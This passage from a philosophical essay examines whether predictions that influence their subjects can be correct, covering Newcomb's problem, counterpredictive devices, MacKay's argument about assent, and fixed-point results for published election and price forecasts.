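The agent can believe all this without believing that the predictor expected two boxes, just as someone can know that a friend has bet on Saturday's match without knowing which team she backed. So C2 doesn't turn into C3. The phrase "how many boxes it will take" can refer to a future event whose outcome the agent doesn't know yet, though Maitzen and Wilson assume that it must either be short for a longer phrase or mean "two boxes".

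Even a description that does have to contain itself can be finite. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the *recursion theorem*, which implies that a program can use its own complete text. Let $F$ be any computable procedure that takes a program's text and an input and produces an output. Then there is a program $e$ such that, for every input $x$,

$$e(x) = F(e, x).$$

The following program, written in the language Python, counts the characters in its own text:

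```
s = 's = %r\ntext = s %% s\nprint(len(text))'
text = s % s
print(len(text))
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with `%r` marking the gap where the template itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, which produces the program's exact text. The third line prints the number of characters in that text, which is 75 including the two line breaks. If the program had to store a complete copy of itself, that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. The program avoids this by storing the template and an instruction for filling its gap.

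A programmer could use the same method to write an agent that contains a full description of Newcomb's problem, including its own role as the agent and its own text. The theorem gives the program its own text but not its output. If the program ran its own text to find out what it would choose, that run would start another, and the program would never finish. Two programs that simulate each other can get stuck in the same way. But an agent doesn't need to run itself to know that someone has predicted it.

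### Endless levels of belief

In the usual statement of Newcomb's problem, the rules are *common knowledge*, meaning that the agent knows them, the predictor knows that the agent knows them, and so on. If common knowledge were an endless list of separate beliefs, no finite mind could have it.

Logicians also define it as a fixed point. Let $R$ be the rules of the problem. Then $C$, the claim that the rules are common knowledge, is the weakest claim for which

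$$C = \text{both the agent and the predictor know that } R \text{ and } C \text{ are true}.$$

(The word "weakest" is needed because a self-contradictory claim would also fit the equation.) Anyone can derive as much of the list as they like from this one line. If $C$ is true, the agent and the predictor both know the rules. Since both also know $C$, both know that both know the rules, and so on. Neither has to go through the list. If someone reads the rules aloud to them in the same room, each can see that the other has heard.

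A model with only two possibilities can settle infinitely many claims about who knows what. In one, the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and in the other, it expected the agent to take two. The predictor knows which is true, but the agent doesn't. The rules are the same in both cases, so both the agent and the predictor know them. It is also true in both cases that they both know the rules, so they both know that too, and the same reasoning applies at every further level.

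Maitzen and Wilson say in a note that common knowledge generates a regress of its own, but they doubt that this makes every version of the prisoner's dilemma incomprehensible. In another note they compare their endless claim about the players' beliefs with a short one, that each player's payoff depends on whether she believes the other will cooperate. They deny that the two claims are equivalent, but they accept that the short claim, together with the other rules of the game, implies the endless one. If so, a player who grasps the short claim and the other rules has everything she needs to derive any level of the regress.

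An agent's belief that someone is predicting it can be just as compact. Suppose its belief state includes this list:

1. Two boxes are in front of me, and the clear one holds $1,000.
2. A predictor has forecast what I will choose in the situation described by items 1 to 3.
3. The predictor has been right in 99% of past cases.

Item 2 refers to the list that contains it, but the list still has only three items. The agent applies its update and decision rules to the list as written, so a predictor can copy the list word for word and apply the same rules without expanding item 2. A person's brain presumably stores the belief in some other form, but that form must also be finite if the brain can hold only a finite amount of information. When the person faces the boxes, their brain is in one definite state, and a predictor that knows this state, the inputs and the laws can work out what happens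 next.

This would be true even if Maitzen and Wilson were right that nobody understands Newcomb's problem. People who hear the problem still choose, even when they are confused. The predictor has to predict the choice that follows from the agent's actual beliefs, including the muddled ones.

### Working through every level

Suppose the agent doesn't just believe that it is being predicted but really tries to work through the levels. It guesses what the predictor expected, works out what it would choose if that guess were right, takes this choice as its next guess, and repeats. There are only four ways it can respond:

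| Choice if the predictor expected one box | Choice if the predictor expected two | Successive conclusions, starting from a guess of "one box" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | Both, both, both, ... |
| One | One | One, one, one, ... |
| One | Both | One, one, one, ... |
| Both | One | Both, one, both, one, ... |

In the first three rows, the agent reaches its answer at the first step, and further levels don't change it. A convinced two-boxer is in the first row. Only an agent that does the opposite of what it thinks the predictor expected keeps switching its answer forever.

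Holmes is that kind of agent, but he has a deadline. Suppose he starts out intending to go to Dover and changes his mind every ten seconds. If the train stops at Canterbury after 95 seconds, he has changed his mind nine times, so he gets off there. A predictor that knows his method and his speed can work this out by running through the changes once, or by checking whether their number is odd. If Holmes takes nine seconds over each change instead of ten, he changes his mind a tenth time and stays on the train, so a small error about his speed can reverse the prediction. This is a serious difficulty for a real forecaster, but not for one that knows the agent's state exactly.

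If an agent has no deadline and goes back and forth forever about whether to take one of Newcomb's boxes or both, it never chooses, so the predictor has no choice to get wrong. Morgenstern joked in his 1935 article that so much thinking might leave Holmes and Moriarty unable to act. Newcomb's problem requires an agent that does choose, and the predictor has to model the agent's thinking only until it chooses.

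### Newcomb's problem as a disguised Liar paradox

Peter Slezak agrees with Maitzen and Wilson that Newcomb's problem is defective. In *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006), he counts himself, Maitzen, Wilson, Roy Sorensen and Graham Priest among the defenders of a "no box" view, which holds that neither choice is right because the problem is ill-formed or incoherent.

However, Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks the regress is only a symptom of a circle. He compares the problem to the Liar paradox, which comes from the sentence "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Maitzen and Wilson had used the same comparison to suggest that something can look comprehensible without being so, since on one standard approach the Liar sentence expresses nothing at all. Slezak replies that a meaningless sentence couldn't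 produce a paradox. In his view, people understand both the Liar and Newcomb's problem perfectly well, and what they understand is contradictory. He derives the contradiction like this:

1. The agent chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts.
2. The predictor predicts whatever the agent chooses.
3. So the agent chooses the opposite of whatever it chooses.

He compares the predictor to a mirror. The predictor's move is a copy of the agent's own, so an agent that thinks it is playing against someone else is really trying to outguess itself.

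The derivation is valid, but Newcomb's problem doesn't include step 1. The agent can't see the prediction and has no reason to follow such a rule. An agent that did the opposite of every prediction would take only the opaque box whenever the predictor had left it empty, and would get nothing. Agents who hope to outwit the predictor have a different aim, which is to take both boxes after it has predicted that they will take one. If they fail, they have taken both boxes after the predictor predicted both, which is not contradictory. Without step 1, step 2 requires only that the prediction match the choice, and it can do so whether the agent takes one box or both. Slezak's version of the problem doesn't fully include step 2 either, since his predictor is right only 95% of the time.

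Slezak also argues that only the brain state at the moment of decision matters. The predictor acts earlier, so this state can't cause the prediction unless causes can work backwards in time. If the predictor relies on an earlier brain state, he says, the agent might depart from what the scan showed by the time of the decision. This objection works against a snapshot of the agent's inclination but not against a full simulation, which covers the time between the scan and the choice. The earlier state can lead both to the prediction and, together with later inputs, to the choice.

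Slezak's own proposal to use brain recordings makes it harder to believe that the set-up is contradictory. A computer would fill the opaque box according to the recording, just before the subject is aware of deciding. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, says that such an experiment is easy to carry out and supports his analysis. But every trial would end with a definite choice and a definite sum of money, and a contradictory set of events can't happen. He could answer that the contradiction lies in the question of what the agent *should* choose, but that claim about rational choice wouldn't stop anyone from predicting what the agent *will* choose.

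*Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) defends Newcomb's problem as legitimate against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak and Priest. Burgess compares it to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone will receive a large prize for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not they then drink it. He holds that in both cases an agent can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. In an earlier version of this approach, Burgess advised the agent to commit to one-boxing before the scan. Slezak rejects that version because a reliable predictor would foresee any later switch. This seems right about prediction, but a predictor that foresees the switch only has to leave the opaque box empty, which involves no paradox.

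Some choices do have the structure of the Liar. In the Irrational Man paradox, which Gaifman discusses, Adam can win $100 at a game of checkers, but his opponent promises him $1,000 if he plays irrationally. If losing on purpose is irrational, Adam gives up $100 to gain $1,000, which makes it rational. If it is rational, he loses the $100 and gets no bonus, which makes it irrational. Adam's payment and the rationality of his play therefore depend on each other. In Newcomb's problem, the payment depends on the agent's choice and on a forecast that is already fixed, and neither depends on whether the choice was rational. The agent's choice would depend on the forecast in the way Slezak's first step requires only if someone told the agent what the forecast was.

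## Agents that are told the prediction and do the opposite

A *counterpredictive* device does the opposite of any prediction it learns. Ismael uses the example of a box with a red light, a green light and a slot for predictions. The red light flashes if somebody feeds in the prediction "green", and the green light flashes if they feed in "red". The box has no free will and involves no chance. As she points out, anyone can write a deterministic program that outputs 0 when told it will output 1, and 1 when told it will output 0.

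If a machine is built to do the opposite of whatever prediction it is given, a predictor that has to give it a prediction will be wrong, however much the predictor knows. Michael Scriven brought such counterpredictive agents into the debate about determinism in 1965, although his agent calculates the prediction itself instead of hearing it from the predictor. A contrary person can behave the same way, as could the agent in Newcomb's problem if both boxes were transparent. Philosophers disagree about whether the predictor in these cases lacks knowledge or just can't announce what it knows.

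### Two equations that can't both hold

Rummens and Cuypers reconstruct the argument as a sequence of events. At time $t_0$, someone asks the predictor what an agent will do. At $t_1$, the predictor writes its prediction $P$, either 0 or 1, on a slip of paper. At $t_2$, the agent performs an act $A$, also 0 or 1, such as voting in a referendum. The prediction has to equal the act, and the act is the opposite of the prediction:

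$$P = A, \qquad A = \text{not-}P.$$

Together these give $P = \text{not-}P$, which is false for both 0 and 1.

*One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2025) lists three conditions behind this result: the predictor is embedded in the same world as the agent, the agent learns the prediction before it acts, and the agent then does the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers state only the last two because they take it for granted that the predictor is embedded.

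Carrying out the experiment produces no contradiction. Suppose the predictor is instructed to write 0 whenever it can't find a solution. It writes 0, and the agent does 1. Anyone who knows about the instruction can foresee this, including the predictor. But the predictor can't correct its error, because if it wrote 1, the agent would do 0. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that the failure doesn't come from ignorance and doesn't show that the agent's act is undetermined.

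Some earlier writers, including David Lewis and Jane Richardson, treated the problem as a race between two calculators. The predictor works out how the agent will respond to its first prediction and secretly forms a second one. If the agent learns the second prediction, it does the opposite, so the predictor needs a third, and whichever calculates faster wins. Rummens and Cuypers end the race by fixing $t_1$, so that the agent has until $t_2$ to respond to whatever is on the slip at $t_1$. An infinitely fast predictor would do no better, because it would alternate between 0 and 1 without reaching a last answer.

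Most people are less contrary than the box. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that someone might defy a prediction only under certain conditions, such as when she discovers that the predictor is trying to manipulate her. Ruth, the restaurant customer, might order the fish after the waiter has predicted it, but switch to soup if she learns that he made the prediction to get rid of old fish. Her response is just as deterministic as the box's. A waiter who has to announce his prediction can be right about her as long as she doesn't learn his motive.

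### When the prediction is one of the causes

Rummens and Cuypers's predictor fails because no answer is correct. Ismael describes what happens if it keeps looking for one. Suppose a programmer tries to predict a counterpredictive program by simulating it. The simulation needs the program's input, which is the very prediction she hopes to get from the simulation. So she first has to predict what she will predict. That gives her new information about what the program will do, so she has to revise her prediction. The revised prediction becomes the input, and she has to revise again.

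With the two lights, the revisions go like this:

| Prediction the predictor expects to feed in | Light that would flash | Revised prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | Red |
| Red | Green | Green |
| Green | Red | Red |

This is a much better argument for endless reruns than ordinary changes of belief, because the full run now has its own result as an input. The predictor can still work out the whole response function $f$, but it can't get a single choice from $f$ without a value for the prediction $P$.

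The argument works only under these conditions:

1. The predictor has to commit itself to one answer while the agent can still react.
2. That answer, or something that depends on it, reaches the agent before it chooses.
3. Every way of calculating the choice from the predictor's data goes through the prediction.
4. The agent's response function has no fixed point.

Ismael states the third condition explicitly. If the box had a timer that flashed the green light at noon whatever was in the slot, the predictor could work out the result from the timer and ignore its own influence. The fourth condition matters because a prediction needs no further revision if it still comes true when the agent learns it.

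Even when all four conditions hold, the predictor needs only two calculations to establish that no announced prediction will be right, because announcing "green" leads to red and announcing "red" leads to green. The revisions are endless only if the predictor keeps searching for a prediction that matches the agent's response. Even infinitely many reruns would not find one, because no such prediction exists.

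Ismael compares the box to a machine that displays answers on a screen. Someone asks it, "Is the answer to this question that is about to appear on the screen 'no'?" Displaying "yes" would be wrong because the answer on the screen isn't "no", and displaying "no" would be wrong because it is. The machine's answer conflicts with itself directly, whereas the box's prediction conflicts with the later flash only because the prediction causes the flash.

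### Whether the predictor lacks information

The box seems to raise a problem for determinism. If the past fixes the future, it seems that a predictor with enough information about the past must be able to predict which light will flash. Ismael replies that no part of a deterministic world can ever have enough information to fix what happens next. One of her reasons is that the predictor could never know that its list of relevant events was complete, and another comes from relativity.

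Suppose the predictor stands beside the box at 11:59 and has to say which light will flash at noon. Signals still on their way, like the starlight that Mary noticed, could affect the result, and the predictor can't know about them until they arrive. On Ismael's account, everything needed to determine which light flashes is in one place only at the moment of the flash, when it's too late to tell the box.

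She thinks this protects a deterministic world from something like time travel. The philosopher John Earman imagined a rocket that fires a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on only if a sensor detects the probe's arrival. If the rocket fires, the probe arrives earlier and prevents the firing. If it doesn't fire, no probe arrives, so the switch stays off and the rocket fires. Information that fixed a future event would create the same loop if someone could feed it into a device built to prevent that event.

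Ismael therefore separates two claims that are both called determinism. One is that the complete state of the universe at one time fixes everything later. The other is that every event follows necessarily from earlier events. She accepts that the first holds in the standard deterministic theories but denies that the second follows from it. In a later talk, *Laplace Meets Gödel* (Ismael, 2024), she extends her conclusion about Laplace's demon, arguing that no such demon could exist in the world under any physical theory.

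Missing information explains why an embedded predictor can't be certain of everything, but not why it gets the box wrong. Even with no information missing, the predictor would fail, as Ismael agrees, because the box does the opposite of whatever the predictor feeds in. And a predictor that lacks information but watches someone else feed in "green" will correctly predict a red flash unless something unforeseen happens, such as a power cut. Limited information makes that prediction slightly uncertain, but the predictor's own announcement is certain to fail because it has to go through the slot.

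### MacKay's argument about assent

The British scientist Donald MacKay argued that nobody can give people a complete and correct description of their own future, even people who have no wish to defy it. He presented "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" in Venice in 1958 and published a revised version in 1960, according to WOSC's list of his publications, *Donald MacKay*.

MacKay assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork. He imagined a cerebroscope, an instrument that shows an observer every detail of someone's brain (Coghill, 2023, *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*). The observer can use it to predict what the person will do. But the person's beliefs are also stored in their brain, so if they come to believe the observer's description, their brain changes and the description is no longer accurate.

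In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) says that a claim deserves *unconditional assent* if anyone who accepts the theory and data behind it is logically committed to it. Astronomers' predictions of eclipses meet this standard. A description of a person's future brain state can meet it for observers who don't share it with that person, but not for the person it describes.

One reply is that the observer should allow for the change that the prediction causes. Suppose an instrument represents the relevant part of a woman's brain as a number. It will read 40 if she hears no prediction or doesn't believe the one she hears. If she believes a prediction, it will read 40 plus half the predicted number. If she believes "40", the reading will be 60, so the prediction will be wrong. But if the observer tells her "80" and she believes it, the reading will be $40 + 40 = 80$, as predicted.

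MacKay had an answer to such adjusted descriptions. The prediction "80" is correct if she believes it, but if she rejects it, the reading is 40 and she was correct to reject it. She can accept all the observer's theory and data without having to believe the prediction, because its truth depends on whether she believes it. So MacKay's argument, unlike the argument about the two lights, applies even if the response function has a fixed point.

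P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans criticized MacKay in 1970 and again in 1972. Rummens and Cuypers, who side with them, say that MacKay counts a prediction as true only if it would come true regardless of whether the agent is told of it or believes it. By this standard, no statement about a future human action is true or false, even if an observer predicts the action exactly and never tells the agent. Rummens and Cuypers find the standard implausible because it would require the action not to depend on earlier events that help cause it. They credit Evans and Landsberg with showing that the standard also begs the question of whether free will is compatible with determinism.

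Landsberg and Evans are right about truth, and MacKay seems right about assent. In the example, if nobody says anything to the woman, the reading is 40, and an observer who wrote "40" in a notebook made a true prediction. She could not have believed that prediction without making it false, but this odd fact about her relation to it doesn't make the observer's prediction wrong. Coghill also objects that MacKay's argument commits the *modal fallacy*, which roughly means treating a conclusion as necessary because it follows necessarily from something else. He thinks a version of the argument that explicitly compares possible worlds avoids the fallacy.

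A change in someone's brain doesn't always change their choice. If the waiter tells Ruth that she will order the fish, he changes something in her brain, but she may order the fish anyway. If she would order it whatever she believed about his prediction, then she would be right to believe the prediction, even though she wouldn't be right to believe a detailed description of her brain. MacKay claimed only that the indeterminacy would affect actions "in significant cases".

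### The book of life

In *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a man who finds a book that correctly describes his whole life, including his future. The man tries to prove the book wrong by acting differently, but what it predicts still comes true.

Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) quotes a passage in which a man tries to refute a book that predicts his actions by avoiding one of them. He remembers that the action was due at 3:19. It is now 3:21, so he thinks he has succeeded. To make sure, he looks through the book and reads "He is reading this sentence", which is an entry for 3:21. He realizes that he had the time wrong. The clock still shows 3:21, so he hasn't refuted the book.

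The entry comes true because he reads it, and he fails to defy the book because he misremembers a time. Goldman's story shows that someone in a deterministic world can read true predictions of his own actions even if he wants to make them false, so revealed predictions don't always fail. But the book can stay accurate only if, every time the man reads an entry early enough to respond, his response happens to make it true. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book is possible but dismiss it as a quirky exception, because the laws of nature don't guarantee these coincidences.

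Ismael makes a similar point about stories in which a time traveller tries to kill his grandfather and slips on a banana peel. One such accident is believable, but if perfect predictors regularly met working counterpredictive devices, something would have to go wrong every time. The starting conditions of the universe would have to lead to all these failures. Anyone writing a book of life for the two-light box would face the same difficulty. As long as the box reads the relevant entry in time and works properly, no entry about which light will flash can be true.

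### Knowing without announcing

A third party who keeps silent can predict the box perfectly well. She knows how the predictor works, so she knows that it will feed in "green", and she writes "red" in her notebook. Rummens and Cuypers make this more general by considering an external predictor, which knows the initial state of the universe, $U_0$, and the laws. Let $g$ be the rule that gives the embedded predictor's answer from that state, and $h$ the rule that gives the agent's act. The external predictor's own answer is $P^*$:

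$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0), \qquad P^* = A.$$

An external predictor has three equations in three unknowns. It works out $P$ and $A$, then sets $P^*$ equal to $A$. An embedded predictor has three equations but only two unknowns, because its last equation has to be $P = A$. The initial state has already fixed $P$ and $A$, and nothing guarantees that they are equal.

Nobody can build a device that defies an external predictor in the same way. Its act $A$ would have to satisfy $A = \text{not-}P^*$, where $P^*$ is the external prediction, but $P^* = A$, so the act would have to be the opposite of itself. The device can't respond to the external prediction because that prediction isn't an event in its world.

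A third party who keeps her prediction to herself still affects the box slightly. Her body exerts a gravitational pull on it, and writing in a notebook gives off a little heat. Rummens and Cuypers say that an embedded predictor can never be completely cut off from what it predicts. But we can predict Jupiter's position without accounting for the effect of our calculations on its orbit. Her effect on the box is also negligible, because its circuit responds only to what is in the slot.

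The predictor could do what the third party does. It can feed "green" into the slot and write "red" in a notebook that the box can't read. The prediction in the notebook is correct, although the announced one is wrong. The predictor also has complete control over the color of the flash, because it can get a red flash by announcing a green one. In this case, the predictor knows exactly what the box will do, but it can't announce its prediction to the box without making the prediction wrong.

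Suppose, however, that the box has a wire to the predictor's memory and does the opposite of any prediction stored there. Then the predictor can't know which light will flash next, even if it announces nothing. The third party can still know, as long as the wire doesn't reach her. Rummens and Cuypers describe the agent's act as unpredictable for every possible embedded predictor. That is true if predicting the act includes letting the agent know the answer, but not if a hidden prediction counts.

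### Takács's case for a logical limit

Takács rejects this way of limiting the result. In her example, a supercomputer called SIP9000 must press a button at 11:59 to predict whether a blue or a red bulb will light at noon, and a circuit called the "Negator" then lights whichever bulb it didn't predict. She argues that the failure has a deeper cause than the button, which is that no physical agent can predict itself. Once a predictor influences an agent, she says, the two form a single system, so the predictor is trying to predict its own behaviour. She concludes that complete prediction is impossible "even in a Platonic sense", meaning even for an ideal, non-physical predictor.

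Her main example adapts MacKay's argument to a man named Peter, who uses a computer to predict his own decision. Let $L$ be the laws and $S$ a description of his brain and everything else relevant. She reasons as follows:

1. $L$ and $S$ together imply the prediction $P$.
2. Peter reads $P$ on his monitor, which changes his brain.
3. The correct description is now $S'$, which consists of $S$ and the new fact that he has learned $P$.
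4. $L$ and $S'$ imply a different prediction, $P'$, and if Peter reads that as well, the process begins again.

The problem is in combining the first and last steps. Adding a premise to a valid argument never removes its conclusion, so if $L$ and $S$ imply $P$, they still imply it after we add that Peter has learned $P$. If he does something else, then either $S$ left out the monitor or $L$ and $S$ never implied $P$. A complete description would include the monitor and its effect on Peter. It would imply both what appears on the screen and what he then does, and the two might differ. Takács says in a note that a prediction takes time to compute, so its result counts as new information when Peter learns it. The result is new to Peter, but $S$ already determines that he will read it.

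If Peter does the opposite of whatever prediction he reads on his screen, that prediction can't be right. But Takács says only that reading it *may* change what he does. If he reads "one box" and then takes one box, he has predicted himself correctly. Takács also claims that he can always contradict the prediction, but that doesn't mean he always will. If Peter is deterministic, whether he does so on a given occasion is already determined.

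An external predictor can predict Peter in either case by calculating what the screen will show, how he will respond and what he will finally do. It can also predict SIP9000 and the Negator together as a single system, since predicting that system from outside isn't self-prediction. Takács even accepts that a physical predictor may be right about another agent that is completely independent of it, which is enough to allow a prediction that the agent doesn't see.

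Her claim about ideal predictors relies on Victor Gijsbers, who argued in 2023 that being outside the universe doesn't help a predictor that reaches its answers by the same step-by-step procedure as a physical one. If the agent can carry out that procedure too, it can work out the prediction without being told and do the opposite. This is a serious challenge to an external predictor that has to use such a procedure, but only if the agent can finish the calculation before it acts. The two-light box doesn't do this calculation, so an external predictor can be right about it every time.

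## Predictions that stay true after the agent believes them

The two-light box makes every prediction it reads false, but few response functions do this. When an agent has only two possible acts, there are four possible response functions, and three of them have a fixed point, which is a prediction that stays true after the agent believes it. When the prediction is a quantity, such as a price or a share of the vote, economists have proved that a fixed point exists under fairly mild conditions, so the predictor can tell people what they will do and still be right after they react.

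### Four ways to respond to a prediction

Suppose the waiter tells Ruth that she will order the fish or that she will order the soup. She can respond in one of these ways:

| Ruth's response function | Her order if he says "fish" | Her order if he says "soup" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fish | Fish | Fish | "Fish" |
| Always soup | Soup | Soup | "Soup" |
| Comply | Fish | Soup | Both |
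| Defy | Soup | Fish | Neither |

If Ruth orders whatever the waiter announces, he will be right whether he says "soup" or "fish". Even if she would have ordered the fish had he said nothing, he can announce "soup" and be right. This is a perfect prediction rather than a lucky guess, because he knows how she responds, but he is also choosing her dinner. Someone who knew everything about Ruth but nothing about the waiter couldn't predict what she would order.

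Longer menus leave more room for defiance. With $n$ dishes there are $n^n$ response functions, and $(n-1)^n$ of them have no fixed point, because for each announcement Ruth can pick any of the other $n-1$ dishes. That is 1 in 4 for two dishes, 8 in 27 for three, and about 37% for a very long menu. (These are proportions of possible functions, not estimates of how many customers behave like this.)

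### Predicting a quantity

Ruth can defy the waiter because there is no option between fish and soup. Quantities can have values in between, so if a low forecast leads to a result above it and a high forecast leads to a result below it, some forecast between the two may lead to exactly the predicted result.

Two papers published in 1954 used this idea to argue against Morgenstern's claim that people's reactions make any widely accepted forecast fail. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, considered prices, and Herbert Simon's paper considered elections. Grunberg and Modigliani called hidden predictions private and revealed ones public.

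*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, gives a simple version of the 1954 result. Let $p$ be the published prediction and $f(p)$ the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. If $f$ is continuous, at least one $p$ satisfies $f(p) = p$. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough change in the prediction changes the outcome only slightly.

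Simon's argument for this can be drawn in a square, with the prediction along the bottom and the outcome up the side. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the prediction. The response function is drawn as an unbroken line within the square, from the left edge to the right. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the outcome can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, because the outcome can't be above 1. So it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, the prediction comes true.

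Let $g(p) = f(p) - p$. Then $g(0) \geq 0$ and $g(1) \leq 0$, so if $g$ is continuous, it must equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1, by the intermediate value theorem. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties or the prices of many goods.

*Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) reprints Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that boundedness and continuity are sufficient but not necessary for a correct public prediction. A response function that jumps may still cross the diagonal elsewhere. They also assumed that a correct private prediction is possible, and concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events lie in making one. In the terms used for Newcomb's problem, they assumed that somebody can do the full run for any given announcement, and asked whether the announcement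 can match the result.

### An election forecast that allows for its own effect

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home when they think she is safe, so if a pollster publishes the share $p$, she gets

$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p.$$

A forecast of 60% would be correct if the pollster kept it private, but publishing it lowers the candidate's share to 50%. A forecast that stays correct after publication must satisfy $p = 0.8 - 0.5p$, which gives $p = 0.8/1.5$, or about 53.3%. If the pollster publishes that figure, the candidate gets 53.3%, nearly seven points less than if the forecast had stayed private.

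The pollster could instead start with a guess, work out the vote it would produce, use that as the next guess, and keep going. This is the endless rerun from the two-light box, applied to a quantity. Starting from 0.5, it soon settles down. But suppose voters react much more strongly, so that the vote is $1.1 - 1.2p$, or the nearest possible share if that falls below 0 or above 1. The equation $p = 1.1 - 1.2p$ has the solution 0.5, so a correct forecast exists. A pollster who starts at 0.6 and reruns the prediction never finds it:

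| Number of reruns | Vote is $0.8 - 0.5p$ | Vote is $1.1 - 1.2p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.5375 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 0.707 |
| 8 | 0.533 | 0.930 |
| 9 | 0.533 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.533 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.533 | 0 |

Each rerun multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the slope of the response function. With a slope of −0.5, each guess is half as far from the fixed point as the last and on the opposite side, so the guesses converge on it. With a slope of −1.2, each guess is 20% farther away than the last, until the guesses reach the limits of 0 and 1 and then alternate between them forever.

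Rochberg suggested treating an infinite hierarchy of reactions as a power series, and the election fits this nicely. Starting from a forecast of zero, the reruns with the milder voters add up to

$$0.8\left(1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 - \tfrac18 + \dots\right) = \frac{0.8}{1.5} \approx 0.533.$$

The infinitely many levels of reaction have a finite total, which the pollster can calculate in one step. With the voters who react more strongly, the same method gives $1.1(1 - 1.2 + 1.44 - \dots)$, which has no finite total, although the equation still has a solution.

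Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem is that a correct prediction exists, whether or not a particular sequence of wrong ones leads to it. In 1963, the philosopher Roger Buck mistakenly thought their result depended on the adjusted predictions converging, so that the forecaster eventually catches up with the people reacting. Grunberg and Modigliani called this an "admittedly tempting mistake" in their reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965).

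The pollster with the stronger voters can search better by averaging each guess with the vote it would produce and using the result as the next guess. The guesses then go 0.6, 0.49, 0.501, 0.4999. For a single quantity, repeated halving works for every continuous response function. The pollster checks whether announcing the midpoint of the range would produce a vote above or below that midpoint, keeps the half that must contain a fixed point, and repeats. Ten checks narrow the answer to within a tenth of a percentage point.

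A pollster who knows $f$ can do all these calculations before publishing anything. A forecaster who can learn $f$ only by publishing forecasts will publish some wrong ones along the way. Companies that use machine learning are often in this position. They train a model on data about people, the model's predictions change what people do, and they train it again on the new data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a theorem from 2020 about when this retraining converges. Under certain conditions on how the company scores errors, each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. Here $\epsilon$ measures how much the data shift when the model changes, $\beta$ measures how much a shift in the data can change the direction that improves the model, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the score worsens away from the best model. If $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$ is less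 than 1, retraining converges, as the reruns do with the milder voters.

### Knowing how people will respond

The pollster's equation is only as accurate as its response function. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation describing the market, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. He concludes that a correct public prediction may exist even if no forecaster ever finds it.

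Belief makes a noticeable difference in the election. Suppose half the voters ignore the forecast and give the candidate 60% whatever it says, while the other half react as before. The vote is now

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.5p) = 0.7 - 0.25p,$$

and the correct forecast is 56%. A pollster who wrongly assumes that everyone believes the forecast will publish 53.3%, and the candidate will get 56.7%.

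Palacio-Vera argues that ignorance of this kind matters less when people learn from their mistakes. He models a large group in which "trackers" do what they expect most others to do and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers choosing the emptier of two roads. After each round, everyone corrects their expectation by a fraction $\alpha$ of the last error. If all are hermits and $\alpha = 1$, the group overshoots forever. If $\alpha$ is smaller, the swings die away and the group settles at a level that doesn't depend on what anyone expected at the start. A forecast of that level eventually comes true even if many people doubted it. This helps with long-run forecasts, but not with predicting a single election.

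When people each do what they expect others to do, they can make a prediction come true by believing it. In a bank run, depositors leave their money in the bank if they expect others to leave theirs, and otherwise withdraw it. Palacio-Vera finds that any forecast of how many will stay can come true if everyone believes it. A public prediction can therefore succeed where a private one fails, because without an announcement the depositors' expectations might shift in ways the forecaster can't foresee. Grunberg and Modigliani instead start with an accurate private prediction and ask whether a public one can also be accurate. The advantage of public prediction in the bank run depends on the forecaster's ignorance, since a predictor that knew every depositor's belief state and inputs could predict the run privately as well.

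If trackers only partly believe a forecast, the forecaster can no longer make any announcement it chooses come true. In Palacio-Vera's example, the result is half of whatever the forecaster announces, so announcing 7/8 produces 7/16. The forecaster can know this and correctly predict 7/16 in private, but the only announcement that would come true is zero.

### Whether responses are continuous

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's proof in the early 1980s. He thought it illegitimate to treat votes as a continuous variable, since voters come in whole numbers. He also denied that mathematics alone can establish facts about the world, even facts about what is possible. And he thought the proof was unnecessary, because people already knew from experience that published election forecasts can be right.

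Aubert's point about whole numbers is correct, and sometimes it matters a great deal. Suppose 101 people vote, and each extra vote in the forecast for a candidate reduces her actual total by one, so a forecast of $n$ votes produces $101 - n$. A correct forecast would have to be 50.5 votes. The pollster can get within one vote by forecasting 50 or 51, but every possible forecast is wrong about who wins. If the forecast is 50 votes or fewer, it implies that she loses, but she gets at least 51 and wins. If it is 51 or more, it implies that she wins, but she gets at most 50 and loses.

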